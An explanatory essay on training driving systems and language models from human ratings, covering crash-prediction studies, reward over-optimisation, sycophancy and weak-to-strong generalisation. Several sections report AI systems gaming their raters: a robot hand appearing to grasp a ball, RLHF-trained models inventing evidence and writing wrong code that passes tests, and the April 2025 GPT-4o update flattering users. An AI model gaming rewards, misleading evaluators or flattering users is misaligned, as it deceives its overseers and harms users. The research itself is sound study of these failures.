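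People who overrate their own driving may still judge a stranger's driving well. People also seem to know something about their own risk. West and Hall (1998), in *Accident liability of novice drivers*, followed 809 British learners after their driving tests. According to TRL, the transport laboratory that published the study, learners who had rated their own chance of an accident higher went on to have more accidents, after allowing for miles driven.

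### Do test results predict crashes?

Driving tests let researchers compare judgments of driving with later crashes. Britain and parts of Australia also require a hazard-perception test. In this test, learners judge traffic without driving, as a rater would, by watching videos and responding when they see danger developing.

*Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test* (Boufous, Ivers and colleagues, 2011) followed 20,822 young drivers in New South Wales. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015) studied new drivers in Queensland for *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026) includes a British study by Wells and colleagues. For comparison, *Driving Skills at Licensure Can Predict Crashes Early in Licensure* (Gotkine, 2023) reports on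 16,914 young drivers in Ohio who took a virtual driving test.

| Drivers compared | Crashes counted | Difference in crash risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed hazard test at least twice, against passed first time (New South Wales) | Police-reported | 83% higher (27% to 163%) |
| Failed road test at least four times, against passed first time (New South Wales) | Police-reported | 79% higher (20% to 165%) |
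| Failed hazard test, against passed (Queensland) | Self-reported | 25% higher (6% to 48%) |
| Highest hazard scores, against lowest passing scores (Britain) | Self-reported | 4.5% lower |
| Worst group on virtual test, against average (Ohio) | Police-reported | 11% higher |

The largest differences come from the few people who failed repeatedly, and in New South Wales the hazard test showed a difference only among men. The Queensland researchers chose the pass mark that best separated drivers who crashed from those who didn't, which probably exaggerates the difference. Estimates also differ on how much introducing the British test helped. Raftery and Wundersitz report 3% fewer crashes of the relevant kind among drivers who had taken it, while a case study submitted to the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, credits the test with an 11% reduction in certain types of accident.

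Other studies found no link. Raftery and Wundersitz describe an American trial by Thomas and colleagues in which hazard-perception scores did not correlate with police-reported crashes over the following year. Hoggarth (2013) cites an Australian study of 266 older drivers, in which those who failed an on-road assessment reported no more crashes than the rest. With so few drivers, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

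In *Cohort Study of Learner and Novice Drivers*, Maycock and Forsyth (1997) studied about 29,500 people who took the British driving test. The errors that examiners recorded, particularly in awareness and anticipation, were associated with accidents over the next three years.

The US National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) found that the road test had only limited value for predicting risky driving. Researchers recruited 1,512 teenage learners in Washington State and used a phone app to record speeding, hard braking and distraction. Learners who lost marks for lane control and speed at junctions were 29% more likely to fall into the high-risk group. Those who struggled with parallel or hill parking were 33% more likely to, although parking rarely causes deaths. The National Academies suggest that learners may drive more safely with an examiner in the car, for example by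 not using their phones.

Passing the test is also a weak predictor of whether a particular person will crash. According to the same report, 97% of teenagers pass within two attempts, yet nearly a third of newly licensed drivers crash in their first year. These figures come from different places, but if both held in one place, at least nine in ten of the new drivers who crashed would have passed by their second attempt.

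Ratings might work better for a driving policy than for a person. An examiner sees a learner for one short drive, but the same policy drives every car, so a developer can combine ratings from thousands of clips. A 25% difference in crash risk barely helps predict whether one teenager will crash, but it would matter a great deal across a fleet. More clips won't help, though, if most raters approve of following too closely.

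A good score may also become a poor sign of safe driving once people train for the test. In the trial by Thomas and colleagues, training improved hazard-perception scores but didn't reduce crashes overall, although trained men crashed less than untrained men. Raftery and Wundersitz warn that training could help learners pass the test without making them any safer.

### Who decides which path is better?

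Some driving systems learn from preferences that people expressed, and others from preferences that a computer calculated. In Waymo's dataset they come from people. But raters can't score every new path that a planner proposes, so Xu and colleagues compare each new path with the three that people rated. For each rated path, the new one earns

score = rating × 0.1^max(0, d − 1)

Here d is the new path's distance from the rated one, divided by the distance allowed. It is calculated separately along the road and across it, and the larger value is used. The new path gets the best of its three scores, averaged over the points three and five seconds ahead. The final score can't fall below 4, even for a path that raters would have given 0.

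If a rated path starts at 25 miles an hour or more, another path can differ from it after three seconds by up to 4 metres along the road and 1 metre to either side and still get the same score. Suppose raters gave 10 to a path that stops 2 metres short of a pedestrian. A path that stops 3 metres further on would hit the pedestrian and also score 10. The raters would surely have marked that path down if they had seen it, so the error comes from the formula used in place of their judgment.

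Human ratings cover situations that are hard to score automatically. A simulator needs the position of every obstacle, which is hard to determine for a flock of birds. It may also penalise a car for leaving the road when that is the best way to avoid a crash. To check their score, Xu and colleagues gave a simple model relevant training data, then more cameras, then several attempts at each scene. The model's average score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. The score therefore reflects improvements that ought to help in difficult scenes, but this doesn't show how well it predicts crashes.

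*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses calculated preferences instead. It adapts direct preference optimisation, a method developed for language models that trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without first fitting a separate reward model.

1. The policy learns to choose from a fixed set of paths, favouring those that are close to the human driver's path and have a high NAVSIM score.
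2. It then proposes several paths for a scene, and the one with the best combination of closeness and NAVSIM score becomes the preferred path.
3. The training program picks a low-scoring path that closely resembles either the human's path or the preferred one, and treats it as the rejected path.
4. Training makes the preferred path more likely relative to the rejected one.

For a preferred path w and a rejected path l, the last step minimises

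loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

where π is the policy, π₀ is the policy before this stage, β is a fixed number, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. At first the policy hasn't changed, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 1, doubling the probability of the preferred path and halving that of the rejected one cuts the loss to 0.22.

When the rejected path resembles the human's, the policy learns which small differences are dangerous. A car that stops 2 metres beyond where the human stopped may hit the vehicle in front, while one that stops 2 metres short is probably fine. Plain imitation penalises both equally, and Waymo's rater score allows the same distance in both directions.

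DriveDPO scored 90.0 on NAVSIM, about two points above the best earlier planners in its comparison but below the human drivers' 94.8. People supplied the recorded driving and the scoring formula but didn't compare any paths, so the method combines imitation with outcome-based training, and its score doesn't show how well people judge driving. Calculated preferences like these are common. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, say that developers typically fine-tune driving models with preferences or rewards designed to suppress collisions.

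### One serious crash in five million miles

A rater will almost never see the events that matter most. Waymo's human benchmark is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. Someone who watches 10,000 miles of ordinary human driving should therefore expect to see

10,000 × 0.21 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.002

serious crashes. At an average of 30 miles an hour, this takes 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, and there is a 99.8% chance of seeing none. To expect a single serious crash, the rater would have to watch 4.8 million miles, which would take about 80 years of full-time work.

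Comparing two policies by counting these crashes takes even longer. If one policy had them at the human rate and the other at half that rate, each would need to drive roughly 220 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Raters shown only difficult scenes would see a serious crash in far fewer miles. In the extreme case where every serious crash happened in the hardest 0.03% of driving, the share Xu and colleagues found, a rater would expect to see one in about 1,400 miles of those scenes, or about 27,000 miles for a car with Waymo's crash record. The true distances are longer because some serious crashes begin in scenes that looked ordinary.

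Raters therefore score signs of danger, such as near misses. The 100-Car study recorded 760 near-crashes in 2 million miles, or about four in every 10,000. That is roughly 1,800 times the rate of serious crashes in Waymo's benchmark, so a rater can quickly see enough near misses to compare two policies. How much they reveal about safety depends on the relation

serious crashes per mile = near misses per mile × serious crashes per near miss

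Counting near misses measures only the middle term. A policy with half as many near misses is twice as safe only if the same share of them turn into serious crashes as before.

The evidence for human drivers is indirect. Raftery and Wundersitz describe a study by Botzer and colleagues that tracked 33 students for six weeks with a phone app. Students with worse hazard perception braked hard more often. Poor hazard perception also predicts crashes in some studies, so hard braking might predict them too, but both correlations are too weak to establish this. SWOV also warns that near-crashes may have different causes from crashes.

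Hard braking is also ambiguous. It may mean that the driver noticed a hazard late, was going too fast, or is more sensitive to risk. The National Academies point out that it can be the right response, for example when a traffic light has just changed. A phone app can't tell these cases apart, but a person watching the video often can.

Measurements from human drivers may not carry over to machines. If a car reacts faster than a person, it could have many close calls but few crashes. Another car might fail to detect pedestrians in dark clothing. It wouldn't brake for them, so a braking sensor would record nothing unusual even when the car narrowly missed one. A rater watching the video could see the close pass and give the car a lower rating. But on the many trips when nobody in dark clothing crosses the road, the rater would see only normal driving.

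## What happens when a system is trained hard on human ratings?

Raters see many near misses but almost no serious crashes, so a policy trained on their ratings is optimized for a proxy for safety. Light training on a good proxy usually helps, but heavy training can do harm. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots and language models, since researchers have studied this effect far less closely in cars.

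### Behaviour that people recognise but can't demonstrate

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which most people can recognise but nobody could demonstrate for it. A person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the robot. A reward model learned to predict the person's choices while the robot practised whatever the model currently scored highest, and the person then compared new clips of that practice. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again. *Preference Transformer* (2023) later reported double backflips from 300 comparisons, using a reward model that could keep track of how many times the robot had turned.

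Training on human ratings sometimes worked better than training on the true score. In the racing game Enduro, a program that drives at random rarely passes another car, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. Human raters rewarded any progress towards passing, and the program trained on their choices did better than one trained on the score with a similar algorithm.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to language. Their models first learned to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then trained on paid raters' comparisons of summaries. Raters preferred summaries from the smaller of two rating-trained models to the Reddit users' 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate. They preferred the larger rating-trained model's summaries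 about 70% of the time, or 65% after the researchers adjusted for their greater length.

So the models surpassed their demonstrators, at least according to raters like those who had trained them. The raters didn't write summaries, so we can't tell whether the models also surpassed the raters. Stiennon and colleagues suggested that, similarly, a car that imitates human driving could be much less safe than one that drives to satisfy human preferences.

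HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in 2025, compares models with doctors. It has 5,000 realistic scenarios and 48,000 scoring criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers and agrees with doctors about as often as doctors agree with each other. OpenAI also tested whether doctors could improve the models' answers. The Decoder reports that they could with models from September 2024, while doctors who wrote answers unaided scored lowest of all. By April 2025 the order had changed, and GPT-4.1 and o3, another OpenAI model, outscored the doctors.

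This is weaker evidence of safer advice than it sounds. OpenAI designed the test and built both the grader and the winning models. Completeness is one of the five things the test scores, which probably favours a model that writes at length over a doctor who writes three sentences. HealthBench Professional, the 2026 successor, deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so that models can't raise their scores just by writing more.

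### Random errors average out

Averaging many ratings, like taking a majority vote among drivers, removes random errors but not shared ones. If every rater scores confident answers 1.5 points too high, the average is also 1.5 points too high.

Reward models average raters' judgments in much the same way. Suppose raters pick the better of two answers 70% of the time. Over 1,000 comparisons, the better answer will win roughly 670 to 730 times, so the fitted reward model will almost certainly rank it higher. If raters instead pick the worse answer 70% of the time because it sounds more confident, the reward model will almost certainly rank the worse answer higher after 1,000 comparisons.

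Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, then repeated the training with random errors in the choices, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. True quality still rose with the number of comparisons in nearly the same pattern.

Some random error remains in any reward model, and a policy that searches for high scores will partly select for it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected effect when quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve. With each quantity measured from its average,

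expected true quality = score × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of true quality and E the variance of the error. If the two are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average is really only 2 points better. The developer will be disappointed, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Random error of this kind therefore can't explain why training sometimes makes a policy worse.

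### A bonus for confidence

Shared errors can do that. Suppose a language model answers hard medical questions whose correct answers can't sound certain. Raters give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and add 1.5 points if the answer sounds confident. The model's candidate answers come in three kinds.

| Candidate answer | Share of candidates | True quality | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
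| Cautious and correct | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious and wrong | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| Confident and wrong | 5% | 0 | 1.5 |

The developer uses best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it rates highest. We can assume that the reward model predicts the raters perfectly. The chosen answer is correct only if none of the n candidates is confident and wrong, and at least one is correct, so

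chance of a correct answer = 0.95ⁿ − 0.35ⁿ

| n | Chosen answer is correct | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 81% | 1.03 |
| 8 | 66% | 1.17 |
| 16 | 44% | 1.28 |
| 64 | 4% | 1.48 |

The average rating keeps rising as the number of candidates, n, increases. At first, choosing among more candidates mostly removes cautious wrong answers, which raters judge correctly. After n = 3, it mostly selects confident wrong answers. These made up only 5% of what the model wrote, so a developer reading a few ordinary answers might not have noticed the problem.

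The collapse depends on the assumption that no correct answer sounds certain. If 1% of candidates were confident and correct, raters would give them 2.5 points. In 95% of cases, a set of 300 candidates would contain at least one such answer, and the reward model would choose it. A bias towards confidence is therefore most dangerous where raters can't tell a confident right answer from a confident wrong one, or where no right answer sounds confident.

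### The over-optimisation curve

Over-optimisation occurs when training goes so far that true quality falls. Measuring it takes a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large reward model and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models to score well on the smaller ones, and tracked the scores the large one gave them.

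They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, introduced earlier as a gap between two policies. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives about 0.4 for n = 3 and 3.2 for n = 64. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the gain in true quality closely followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

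Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. Quality peaks at d = α/2β under the first formula. It returns to its starting level at twice the peak distance under the first formula and at about 2.7 times the peak distance under the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could train against them for longer before quality fell.

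Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same rise and fall with real raters. As they trained harder against an early reward model, people at first liked the summaries more, then less. Eventually, summaries that the reward model scored higher tended to be the ones people liked less.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, with quality judged by GPT-4. DriveDPO, the driving planner described earlier, uses one of these methods, although a formula supplied most of its preferences.

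The newest measurements, from September 2026, add the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence from the starting policy. The reason lies in how selection works. The best of N draws from a bell curve is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, and M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers. Once K is larger than about log M, the policy is moving further than the data can guide it, and over-optimisation becomes likely.

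Extra ratings therefore add surprisingly little. Taken literally, the formula implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the gain by only 40%, and that doubling the gain would take about 130 billion comparisons. The exact formula is less certain than the general pattern. For the smallest reward models, the data fitted log M about as well as √(log M), but they clearly ruled out a gain proportional to M or √M.

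Both scaling studies treated a large reward model's scores as the true scores, so they measure a reward model's errors in predicting its raters' judgments, but not any mistakes the raters make about the world.

### Answers that fool the rater

One of the oldest examples of rater error is a robot hand trained on human comparisons to grasp a ball. Gao and colleagues recall that it learned only to appear to grasp the ball. The reward model may have predicted its raters' judgments accurately.

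*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference-based training. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

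| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent about as long on the trained models' work as on the original models', so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

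In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with this experiment. The training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model was not given the stories at all. Neither the model nor the reward model could work out the right answer, so the model could learn little except persuasion. In the programming task, the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

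They repeated the first of the three set-ups with full stories, a newer language model and a step in which the model reasons before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. They didn't retest the other two set-ups or repeat the human evaluations. Even when they cut the stories again, the newer model's accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose, though it hardly improved.

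People did accept more wrong answers from the models Wen and colleagues trained, but the repaired experiment suggests that ordinary training is much less likely to produce such models when the judge has the facts. A reward model for driving that received only front-camera footage would be like the judge without the story. It couldn't detect whether a lane change had cut off a cyclist behind the car, so training on its scores wouldn't discourage such lane changes.

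### Sycophancy

A language model is sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of the truth. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the problem from raters' comparisons, through a biased reward, to a policy that exaggerates the bias. A little arithmetic shows how large the exaggeration can be. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, and the policy that earns the most after this penalty is

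π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × exp(r(answer) / λ)

where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts out agreeing with the user half the time, and that raters prefer the agreeable answer in 60% of otherwise equal pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, agreement is then worth an extra log(60/40), or 0.41. With λ at 1, the trained model agrees 60% of the time, the same rate at which raters prefer it. It agrees 69% of the time when λ is 0.5 and 98% when λ is 0.1. A mild preference among raters has become something the model almost always does.

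OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic model in April 2025. On April 24, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and restored the previous version over the following two days.

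OpenAI's tests had given it little warning. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the standard evaluations looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, even though the model had been trained partly on user approval.

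OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This counts against the stronger claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because comparisons can never separate a better answer from a more agreeable one. More data from the same users probably wouldn't help. But the earlier GPT-4o was also trained on human judgments and was noticeably less sycophantic, so it matters a lot who does the rating and what they look for.

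### What the remedies achieve

The commonest remedy is the drift penalty. In training, each answer earns

r(answer) − λ log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

so the policy pays for making an answer much likelier than it was at the start. This keeps it close to the kind of answers that raters actually compared. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping early. At any given distance from the starting policy, true quality was no higher with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. In the confidence example, a well-chosen penalty would be like stopping at n = 3. The developer would get 81% correct answers instead of 4%, but the raters' bias would be just as strong, and the ratings alone wouldn't show where to stop.

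A developer can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, and distrust answers on which they disagree. This helps with errors that differ between the models, which are most common for unfamiliar answers. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it. The models all learn from the same raters, so they would all learn the bonus for confidence.

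Other researchers have redesigned the reward model itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models by using each to pick the best of up to 405 answers. The standard model gave its picks the highest scores of the three, but a separate, larger reward model rated those picks lowest and the new Bayesian model's picks highest. This shows that the Bayesian model agreed more closely with the larger model, but not whether people would also prefer its picks.

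Fresh ratings address a different weakness, which is that the policy soon behaves in ways the original raters never saw. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their ratings at the start, some programs playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same volley endlessly. Collecting ratings throughout training prevented this. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that dividing a given amount of training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds

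β × d × log k

to the final quality. Four rounds would add about 1.4βd. They derived this figure from their single-round results and didn't test it. Fresh ratings also don't help if the raters keep making the same mistake. In the confidence example they would simply confirm that people like confident answers.

Only a checkable reward removes the rater's error from training. Wen and colleagues also trained their models on whether the story answers were correct and the programs passed every test. Correctness improved, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the imperfect rewards. For driving, simulated collisions provide a checkable reward, although someone still has to choose the penalties.

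### Safer, or only rated safer?

Training on ratings can make a system safer than its raters when they reliably recognise a danger that they don't reliably avoid. Late braking is probably one such danger, because even raters who sometimes brake late can spot it in a clip. A self-driving car trained on their ratings should brake late less often than they do, as long as the raters can see everything relevant and the developer collects new ratings as the car's driving changes.

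If raters share a blind spot and the policy finds behaviour whose danger they miss, the same training produces a car that looks safer but isn't. Suppose raters like a smooth ride and rarely see a child run out from behind a parked bus. A lightly trained policy might still slow down beside parked buses, because the people it first copied sometimes did. With harder training, it would stop slowing down and get higher ratings for the smoother ride.

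A developer who looks only at ratings can't tell these cases apart. In the confidence example, the average rating kept rising as the answers first improved and then got much worse. To detect the change, the developer needs a measurement that wasn't used in training, such as checked answers for a language model, or collisions and injury claims for a car.

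## Can a weaker judge train a stronger system?

A rater's mistakes matter less if the system being trained already knows more than the rater does. Suppose a driving model has learned from millions of hours of street video to recognise a child's feet beneath a parked bus. Its raters often miss the feet, but they label most other pedestrians correctly. The model might copy the raters and ignore the feet, or it might learn from their labels that the task is to find pedestrians, including the ones they missed. Researchers call the second outcome weak-to-strong generalisation, where a strong student trained only on a weaker teacher's labels outperforms the teacher. When this happens, the ceiling argument's Transmission premise is false, because the teacher's mistakes don't fully carry over to the student.

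### Small models teaching large ones

Without a system far more capable than people, it is hard to test whether people can train one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI worked around this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by using a small language model in place of the human judge and a large one as the student. They took three steps for each task.

1. Train the small model on correct answers, and measure its accuracy on new questions.
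2. Have the small model answer a fresh set of questions, then train the large model on those answers, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with a perfect teacher.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. A negative score means the student did worse than its teacher.

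One of their smaller experiments used photographs. The teacher was AlexNet, an early image classifier that named the right object 56.6% of the time. The student had learned from unlabelled pictures, so it had never seen the names of the objects. After training on AlexNet's answers it scored 64.2%, while training on correct answers brought it to 74.9%. So

PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 42%

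A less capable student recovered 58% of its gap but scored only 60.7%, because its ceiling was 63.7%. A high PGR therefore means that a student is close to the best it could do, which may still be poor.

The main experiments used models related to GPT-4. The largest used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, the largest students typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when they were only slightly stronger than their teachers, but almost none of it when their teachers were the smallest models.

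The third task was to predict which of ChatGPT's answers human raters had preferred, which is what a reward model does. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is the most worrying result, since developers usually use reward models to train systems on human judgment. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably work poorly for systems much more capable than people.

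They found a partial remedy for the language tasks, which was to let the student disagree. Instead of training it on the teacher's answer alone, they used a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's answer + α × student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

Suppose the teacher gives a 30% chance that a statement is true and the student gives 80%, which rounds to 100%. With α at 0.5, the target is 65%, so training now favours "true". For the smallest teacher and largest student, using this mixed target raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or did harm, when teacher and student were close in ability.

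Reward modelling needed a different remedy, which was to train the student on the text of the conversations first, without any ratings. This raised recovery by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

Later results with other models are less encouraging. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to teach a much larger Qwen model. They also tried their own method, in which a classifier estimates whether the student can already answer a question correctly. If it probably can, they train the student on its own answer instead of the teacher's.

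| Test | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR, plain training | PGR, mixed target | PGR, selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| Common-sense reading questions (CosmosQA) | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 21% | 27% | 35% |

The three teachers were about equally accurate, so accuracy alone can't explain why one student recovered nearly half the gap and another almost none of it.

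### Which mistakes the student inherits

Part of the explanation is that a student can only copy mistakes it is able to reproduce. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for tasks where the answer is a number:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Error here means the average squared difference from the truth, and misfit means the average squared difference between the teacher's answers and those of the student trained on them. The student's error falls further below the teacher's as the misfit grows.

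Suppose raters estimate the safe speed for passing each of many parked buses. Their estimates are all 3 miles an hour too high, because that is how everyone in town drives. Mood adds another 4 to half of the estimates and subtracts 4 from the other half. The average squared error is 3² + 4² = 25, so a typical error is 5 miles an hour. The student's cameras don't record the raters' moods, so it can learn the shared error but not the error from mood. Its squared error is therefore 9, which matches the formula: the raters' 25 minus the misfit of 16. The student is typically wrong by 3 miles an hour instead of 5, but it has inherited all of the shared error.

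The proof uses the same geometry as Pythagoras' theorem, with the teacher's error as the longest side of a triangle. It also shows how a more capable student can gain less. If the clips carried time stamps and raters were more lenient before lunch, a student that learned this pattern could reproduce the leniency too, which would reduce both the misfit and the improvement to zero.

The exact result holds only under three conditions. The student must be able to learn the correct rule, it must find the rule closest to its teacher's answers, and the average of any two rules it can learn must also be a rule it can learn. Training only the last layer of a network usually meets the last condition. In simulations, the improvement almost exactly equaled the misfit. On a real dataset of molecular properties, however, the best student had an error of 1.07, above the maximum of 0.90 that the formula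 would give. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the misfit.

A large misfit does not by itself show that the student is right. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model teach the worse one, the misfit measured how much the student had lost instead of how much it had gained. A developer who sees only that the two disagree can't tell whether the student has gained or lost.

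The student also needs some way to learn what its teacher doesn't know. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses how this can happen in a simple image network. Suppose a teacher recognises dogs by their faces but can't recognise tails. Many photographs show both, and the teacher labels those correctly. A student that can recognise both features learns from these photographs that tails also indicate dogs, and can then identify a dog seen from behind.

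With plenty of data, the student in their analysis becomes almost perfect while still disagreeing with some of its teacher's labels. If training continues until the student matches every label, it memorises the mistakes and loses nearly all its advantage. Burns and colleagues saw a similar decline in language models. Stopping training at the best point would have raised the PGR on language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but they could find that point only by checking the models' outputs against the correct answers.

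They also tested how much the kind of mistake matters, using science questions and two equally accurate sets of labels. The student was only slightly more accurate than its labels when the mistakes followed a simple rule that it could reproduce exactly. With random mistakes, it was much more accurate than its labels, as networks trained on randomly corrupted labels usually are.

### Unfamiliar data

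A teacher's mistakes change when it judges something it hasn't seen before. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, compare this to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained a teacher on ordinary photographs, then had it label pictures damaged in 19 ways, such as by blur or fog. In 11 of those cases, the student trained on the labels did worse than its teacher. A carmaker could have the same problem if raters who had only driven in Phoenix labelled clips of snow in Chicago.

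The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers. The student first learns from examples on which all of them agree, then learns how much weight to give each one while it trains on the full set. It usually ended up giving the most weight to the best teacher, without access to the correct answers. In image classification, RAVEN improved on the best alternative by 55%. But if every teacher has the same blind spot, they can agree on wrong answers, and the student starts by learning those.

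*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) also uses agreement to select labels for judging steps of reasoning in biology. Language models read and judge each step, and a separate test counts how often other models reach the known answer when they continue from that step. Because the two methods work so differently, they are less likely to make the same mistakes, though the language models also see the known answer.

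### Learning when to trust the teacher

A more direct approach is to predict which of the teacher's answers are right. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, June 2026) trained a small network to do this from the teacher's internal activity as it finished each answer. The network learned from questions with known answers, then scored the teacher's answers to different questions of the same type. The student trained only on the highest-scoring answers.

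| Task | Teacher | Student before training | After training on unfiltered labels | After training on trusted labels | After training on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2 models | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge, Qwen3 models | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Hard mathematics, Qwen3 models | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |

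Trusted labels worked almost as well as correct answers, even when the teacher solved only about one in 23 mathematics problems. The filter made the most difference in the first row, where unfiltered labels improved the student by 0.9 points and trusted labels improved it by 7.1.

The first row also shows a weakness of PGR, which can be high even when training helps little. After training on unfiltered labels, the student's PGR is (74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1), or 83%, but its PGR would have been 81% with no training because it was already far more accurate than its teacher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement from the student's own starting point. By their measure, the unfiltered labels recovered 12% of the possible gain and the trusted ones 96%.

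The trust network became less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It also needs some correct answers to learn from and access to the teacher's internal activity. Nobody has that access to a human rater, so a carmaker could instead check some ratings against simulated collisions and train a model to predict from the scene which other ratings to trust. It is not known whether this would work for the rare scenes that matter most.

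### The most accurate teacher may not be the best

Li and Cai (2026) showed in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that the raters who make the fewest mistakes, whom developers naturally prefer, can be the wrong choice. A rater's value depends on how much of their error remains in the system trained on their judgments.

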